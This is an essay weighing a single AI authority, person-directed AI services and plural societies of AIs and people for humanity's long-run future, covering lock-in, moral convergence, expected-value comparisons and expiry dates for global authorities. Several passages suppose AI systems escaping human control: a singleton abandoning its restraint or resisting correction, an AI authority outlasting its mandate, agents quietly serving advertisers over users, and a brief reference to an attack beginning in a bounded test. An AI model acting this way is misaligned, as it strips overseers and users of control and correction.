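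Neither one system nor a billion can give everybody everything they want. If two families want the same house, one will be disappointed whether a single AI decides or their two agents bid against each other. A single system could still be benevolent, just as a good judge can be fair to the people she rules against.

Zuckerberg illustrates his view with a superintelligent lawyer, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. If only one person had such a lawyer, he would win even when he deserved to lose. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects justice to become fairer and more efficient. That is plausible if both sides have equally good lawyers and the judge can follow their arguments. But a landlord might be able to pay for a thousand times as much computing power as his tenant, and even equally good lawyers can't fix an unfair law.

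Some conflicts would end better than they do now. Two neighbours' agents might discover that one neighbour wants a bigger house and the other mostly wants morning sun, and agree on a design that neither would have thought of. But the agents might also reach an agreement that harms a third neighbour. And where only a few people can win, better help for everyone doesn't create more winners. If 1,000 students compete for 100 places at a medical school and each gets a superb tutor, they will all learn more, but 900 will still be rejected.

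Personal agents therefore need laws and courts to govern them, and people would have to agree on those through the same imperfect voting and bargaining. According to Fox Business, Zuckerberg accepts at least that government policy will be necessary.

An agent might also serve somebody other than its user. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* reports that Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. An assistant that knows a woman's goals and weaknesses could help her save money or help an advertiser sell her something, and she might not be able to tell which. The News International reports that Meta is building AI into smart glasses that can see what the wearer sees. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction with the service, although it recently added an incognito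 mode.

Even a loyal agent may give people what they ask for while depriving them of something they need. Zuckerberg says his agent plans recipes and orders ingredients for weekend cooking with his daughter. HotNews.ro's *Cel mai mare pericol din manifestul lui Mark Zuckerberg despre AI* asks why the time a father spends choosing a recipe for his child should count as wasted. A preference theorist could reply that the father is free to choose the recipe himself. On an objective-list theory, he may lose something each time he accepts the agent's help, even if he never misses it.

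A billion personal agents could also impose one set of values if one company gave them all the same defaults, steering their users towards similar careers, recipes and opinions. Axios reports that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, so a small group would help to set limits for everyone who uses the models. TechRadar's *I read Mark Zuckerberg's 'The Future is for Everyone' AI manifesto* notes that Meta is itself a big institution, although it warns against leaving AI to such institutions.

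One system can serve many values. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a single general model could be the template for many versions, with its maker keeping basic safety limits and each community adapting the rest. A singleton that ruled as lightly as Bostrom imagines could let monasteries, farms and cities live as they liked, but their residents would depend on its continued restraint. Meta's users could at least switch to a rival's agent, if it offered different values and they could take their records with them.

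## What each account implies for the long run

A singleton that lets monasteries, farms and cities live as they like may one day stop doing so. The harm may last a few decades if people can replace the singleton, or as long as civilisation does if they can't.

Lock-in means that particular values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on LessWrong, counts anything that stays stable for centuries as lock-in.

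Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which covers only states that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. No past regime has met it, because rulers die, heirs disagree and neighbours invade. Even the Egypt of the pharaohs ended after about three thousand years.

An AI that enforced a constitution could avoid most of these endings, partly by checking its goals against backup copies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock in* that institutions built on such systems could pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their claim is about what technology would allow, and somebody would still have to want to use it this way. But a ruler could start without AGI. In one of Forethought's examples, a dictator secures power for ten years, uses that time to find a way to keep it for twenty more, and gets AGI before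 the twenty years are up.

The first division of the galaxy could also make a division of power permanent, because stars are so far apart that a group holding one star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds two other developments that could entrench power: the first immortal people and the ability to alter one's own mind. An immortal ruler who removed his own capacity for doubt would be very hard to outlast or persuade.

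Sceptics reply that the effects of nearly everything people do eventually fade, and the historical record mostly supports them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill says he isn't confident that lock-in events will happen, but he expects the range of possible values for the future, measured by its variance, to shrink by about a third this century. Forethought considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. These are personal judgements, and there is no record of earlier lock-ins to check them against.

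### Survival and a good future

Forethought uses an example to show that the safest choice can be the worse one. In the example, small terrorist groups can make a virus that would kill everyone, and governments are considering a strong world government to stop them. It would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also make society more uniform and authoritarian, reducing the value of civilisation by 5 per cent at all future times. If the future without a world government would be worth 100 provided humanity survives, refusing one gives an expected value of 99 and accepting one gives 95.

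The 5 per cent loss is invented, and the conclusion depends on the loss being permanent. If people could dissolve the government after the first hundredth of civilisation's future, the loss would be 0.05 per cent instead of 5, and accepting it would be clearly better.

Bostrom has defended the simpler rule of maximising the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He counts a permanent global tyranny as one, so the rule covers more than human survival. It works well if nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would improve over time until they were close to the best possible.

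In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) doubt that good futures are so easy to reach. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all free and very happy, without war or environmental destruction. Such a world might still go badly wrong in ways its citizens never notice. The citizens might own vast numbers of conscious computer programs and switch them off after each task. Or they might give every program a vote, and the programs might soon decide everything.

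One way to score a possible future is to multiply separate factors, such as freedom, happiness and the treatment of digital minds. If there are five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each averages 0.5 but their product averages only about 0.03. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the last also gets about 0.03. That low score depends on multiplying, since averaging the factors would give the same future 0.73. The right score is probably somewhere between the two, because treating digital minds badly wouldn't make a society's friendships worthless.

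Many people would also say that the common-sense utopia is close to the best possible future. Hardly anyone would swap it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is intuitive, but argue that most theories with an upper limit on value are still hard to satisfy. For example, if such a theory counts goods and bads separately, even a tiny proportion of suffering adds up to an enormous amount in a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies. Both intuitions and theories are unreliable about numbers this large. The worry about digital minds is more convincing because it doesn't require anyone to care about filling galaxies.

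### Whether later generations would come to agree

If people who survived would reliably discover their moral mistakes and want to correct them, it would hardly matter who held power, because even a world dictator would end up doing the right thing. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that a surprising number of its draft readers believed this.

They have some evidence. Countries abolished slavery and gave women the vote, and the World Values Survey has found that values shift in similar directions as countries grow richer. But people measure moral progress by the values they ended up with, and citizens of a world that Nazi Germany had conquered might also have believed they had made progress. Much past progress also came from victims who campaigned for themselves, which chickens can't do and a digital servant trained never to complain couldn't do either.

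Present agreement may also be misleading. Almost everyone wants health and money because they are useful for almost any purpose. With far more power, a hedonist might turn people into permanently blissful beings, while somebody who values knowledge and friendship would see that as a disaster. Forethought compares moral thinking to walking. Two people who set out from one spot and walk ten metres are still close together, whatever directions they chose, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will have left them far apart.

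Knowing what is right may not be enough either. If there are moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, they may be so demanding that people ignore them or refuse to hear about them. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why everyone would come to the same view.

Some optimists expect great wealth to make people generous, because there is only so much anyone can spend on themselves. Forethought's rough figures for today's billionaires lend little support to this view. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the $800 billion that a 5 per cent return on their $16 trillion would earn. Future people may be so much richer that the comparison fails, but they may also find new selfish uses for money, such as owning galaxies.

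MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if civilisation survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now says 5 to 10 per cent. The estimate is unreliable, since a few arguments were enough to raise it at least fivefold. He raised the estimate because people who disagree can trade. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as many happy lives as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they want.

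Trade requires several parties with something to offer. A dictator has no need to trade, and the fewer people who hold power, the less likely any of them is to have the right values. This is an advantage of a plural world, though a singleton that divided resources among its citizens could share it. The danger is that some parties might make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture millions of them unless people who do care hand over their resources. If he carried out the threat, the harm could outweigh everything the others had gained from trading.

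### One power or ten

Suppose a singleton has a 50 per cent chance of having good values. In the alternative, ten powers divide the world's resources equally, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance. Which is better depends on how the value of the outcome changes with the share of resources held by powers with good values. The last column covers a case in which, half the time, a common cause makes all ten good or all ten bad, and the rest of the time their values are independent.

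| How value depends on the good share | Singleton | Ten independent powers | Ten powers with a common cause half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As the square root of the share | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| All lost if any power is bad | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.25 |

If every extra planet of happy people is worth as much as the last, value is proportional to the share. On that view, ten powers are a safer bet than a single power but have the same expected value, so someone who only wants to maximise expected value should be indifferent between them.

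Measuring value by the square root of resources fits the view that the first resources matter most. A tenth of the world then gives about a third of the possible value, and a quarter gives half. This would be reasonable for someone who mainly wants thriving cultures, great art and unspoilt forests to exist somewhere. Trade could have a similar effect, because good powers may be able to buy what they care about most from powers that don't value it. Ten powers do better than one here because all ten turn out bad only about one time in a thousand.

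In the last row, any one bad power can ruin everything, perhaps with an engineered virus. If each of the ten powers independently has a 50 per cent chance of being good, the chance that all ten are good is 1 in 1,024. To match the singleton's 50 per cent, each would need about a 93 per cent chance of being good.

The ten powers' chances of success are unlikely to be independent, because they might use AI from the same few companies or copy one another's laws. They would then be more likely to all succeed or all fail together. This lack of diversity makes the plural world worse in the square-root case, where good powers can make up for bad ones, but better where one bad power is fatal.

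The 50 per cent chance that a singleton has good values is only an illustration. A power that wins by force may be much less likely to have good values than one that forms by agreement. Values can also be partly good. With several powers, bad ones could attack good ones until only bad ones remained.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) contains an argument for one decision-maker. Suppose a good future requires getting five issues right, including the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. If a separate body decides each issue and is right half the time, all five are right about 3 per cent of the time. A single decision-maker who is right about everything 40 per cent of the time, and otherwise wrong about everything, is much more likely to get all five right, even though it is less likely to get any particular issue right.

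People who judge one issue well often judge another badly, which weakens this otherwise strong argument. Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal, but he owned hundreds of slaves. If a single ruler's judgements on the five issues are as independent as those of five separate bodies, the advantage disappears.

### Four tests

The table shows how supporters of each of the three accounts hope it would work, and the main way it could fail. The judgements about services and plural societies are based mostly on reasoning, since neither has existed at the level of superintelligence.

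| Test | Single decision-maker | AI services directed by people | Society of many AIs and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding catastrophe | Can stop races and ban weapons, but its own failure reaches everyone | No service seeks power, but customers can misuse services or build agents from them | Many failures stay local, but one member may be able to kill everyone |
| Correcting mistakes | Possible only if it accepts correction | People can replace a bad service, if they notice that it is bad | Rivals can criticise and set an example, but may not act together |
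| Room for different ways of life | As much as it allows | As much as people can pay for | Wide at first, but fast-growing groups may squeeze out others |
| Continued human control | Depends on who controls it at the start | Strong for as long as people choose the tasks | Lasts while people have bargaining power |

The judgements about correcting mistakes have the best evidence. During China's Great Leap Forward, from 1958, local officials reported huge harvests that didn't exist, and the government kept collecting grain while tens of millions of people starved. Critics had good reason to keep quiet. A superintelligent ruler could count the grain directly, so it might avoid that mistake. But it could still be wrong about what people need, and they might be afraid to tell it.

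Dictators and wars between independent states have each killed millions, so the evidence on catastrophe points both ways. States have avoided nuclear war since 1945, but eight decades is short compared with the future at stake. Nobody has seen a singleton of any kind, so its ability to prevent disasters is an assumption.

The Amish show how much freedom a tolerant authority can give people to live differently. They reject much modern technology, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Their numbers have grown from a few thousand in 1900 to several hundred thousand. Competition hasn't displaced them, partly because they have large families and can still buy farmland. But they rely on a government that could have decided otherwise, and they might fare worse in an economy where AIs bid for the same land.

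The evidence for human control is the weakest. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* argues that people can have AI's benefits without its risks only if AI remains a human tool. The services account provides for this most directly, because people choose each task, but the attack on Hugging Face began in a bounded test. Human control under this account therefore depends on people continuing to limit their tools when rivals don't. A plural society depends on people keeping their bargaining power, which they may lose once machines can replace them.

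### A narrow authority with plurality elsewhere

No single arrangement does best on all four tests, which is the main attraction of combining arrangements. A narrow global authority could control engineered viruses and the few AI systems that could help anyone make them, while countries, companies and communities decided everything else. Bostrom's coordination argument mostly supports this narrow control.

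In the example with ten powers, an authority that kept bad powers from ruining everything would move the world from the last row of the table to the one above, raising the expected value from 0.001 to 0.70, assuming the square root is right. But somebody might capture the authority and turn it into a world government. Suppose a captor has only a 10 per cent chance of having good values, and nobody can undo the capture. The mixed arrangement then beats the singleton only if the cumulative chance of capture is below about one in three. At 1 per cent a year, the cumulative chance reaches that level in 40 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, it takes about 400.

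Plurality can also go too far. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* warns against a world of millions of independent communities with no way to make anyone contribute to shared goods. Each community would prefer that the others contribute, like the countries that stay out of the virus-detection network. To compel them, the narrow authority would need the power to tax, which would make it less narrow.

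### Whether the authority would stay narrow

There is no direct evidence about an AI authority, and other institutions have differed in whether they expanded beyond their original purpose. The Universal Postal Union has dealt with international mail since 1874 and shows no sign of expanding into other areas. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in the early 1950s, grew into a union with its own parliament, currency and courts. Its members agreed to each step, and Britain was able to leave.

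The US federal government is a less reassuring example. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat an Ohio farmer had grown to feed his own animals, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. An AI authority could similarly claim power over almost any computer or school, because the computer might contribute to a dangerous project and the school might teach somebody the skills for one.

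The postal union has little power to compel anyone, which may be why it stayed narrow. An authority that had to stop the strongest country from building a weapon would need more power. If it also developed the first superintelligence, it might become a world government without anyone planning it. Forethought points out that the project's board would have to decide whom the system obeys, and if that system did nearly all the world's work, the board would decide what happened next, including whether to return power to governments.

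For this reason, it would be safer to separate the body that polices dangerous AI from any body that builds it. People could also give the authority an expiry date. Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Forethought thinks the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

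An expiry date works only if the authority can't prevent its own expiry, and Intelsat had no means of preventing its own. Calendar time may also be the wrong measure. If AI systems do a century's worth of thinking in a year, a 20-year law could far outlast the conditions that justified it. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. If the danger remains when the mandate runs out, members will face strong pressure to renew it without much thought. Requiring a large majority for renewal would make them think harder, but would also let a few countries end a protection that everyone needs.

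### Time to think before permanent choices

People could also agree to delay the choices that are hardest to undo. Some philosophers have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which the risk of catastrophe is low, nothing is urgent, and people work out what to do with most of the resources they will ever have. People would do this thinking themselves, perhaps with AI advisers, whereas under coherent extrapolated volition a machine would predict its result.

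Less ambitious versions look more practical. Governments could ban settling other star systems for a few decades, or make only provisional decisions about the rights of digital minds. If people still disagreed afterwards, they could divide resources among groups with different values, which is known as a "grand bargain". *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that such agreements between major powers could make the future more diverse, which seems better when nobody is sure which values are right.

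Delay could lead to more deaths, since about 60 million people die each year and better medicine from a superintelligence might save many of them. It therefore makes sense to put off claiming galaxies while still pursuing a cure for cancer, although the same powerful system might make both possible. Reflection may also fail to produce agreement, for the same reasons that moral convergence is doubtful. Its result could depend on who designed the AI advisers or on which views people were free to express.

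A long reflection also needs somebody to keep the peace. If one country could settle the galaxy while the others were still thinking, the others would have to stop it or join the race. The same authority that prevented a disaster might also have to prevent settlement until the thinking was finished. Because that power would last as long as the reflection did, the authority would have a reason to say that people hadn't thought for long enough.
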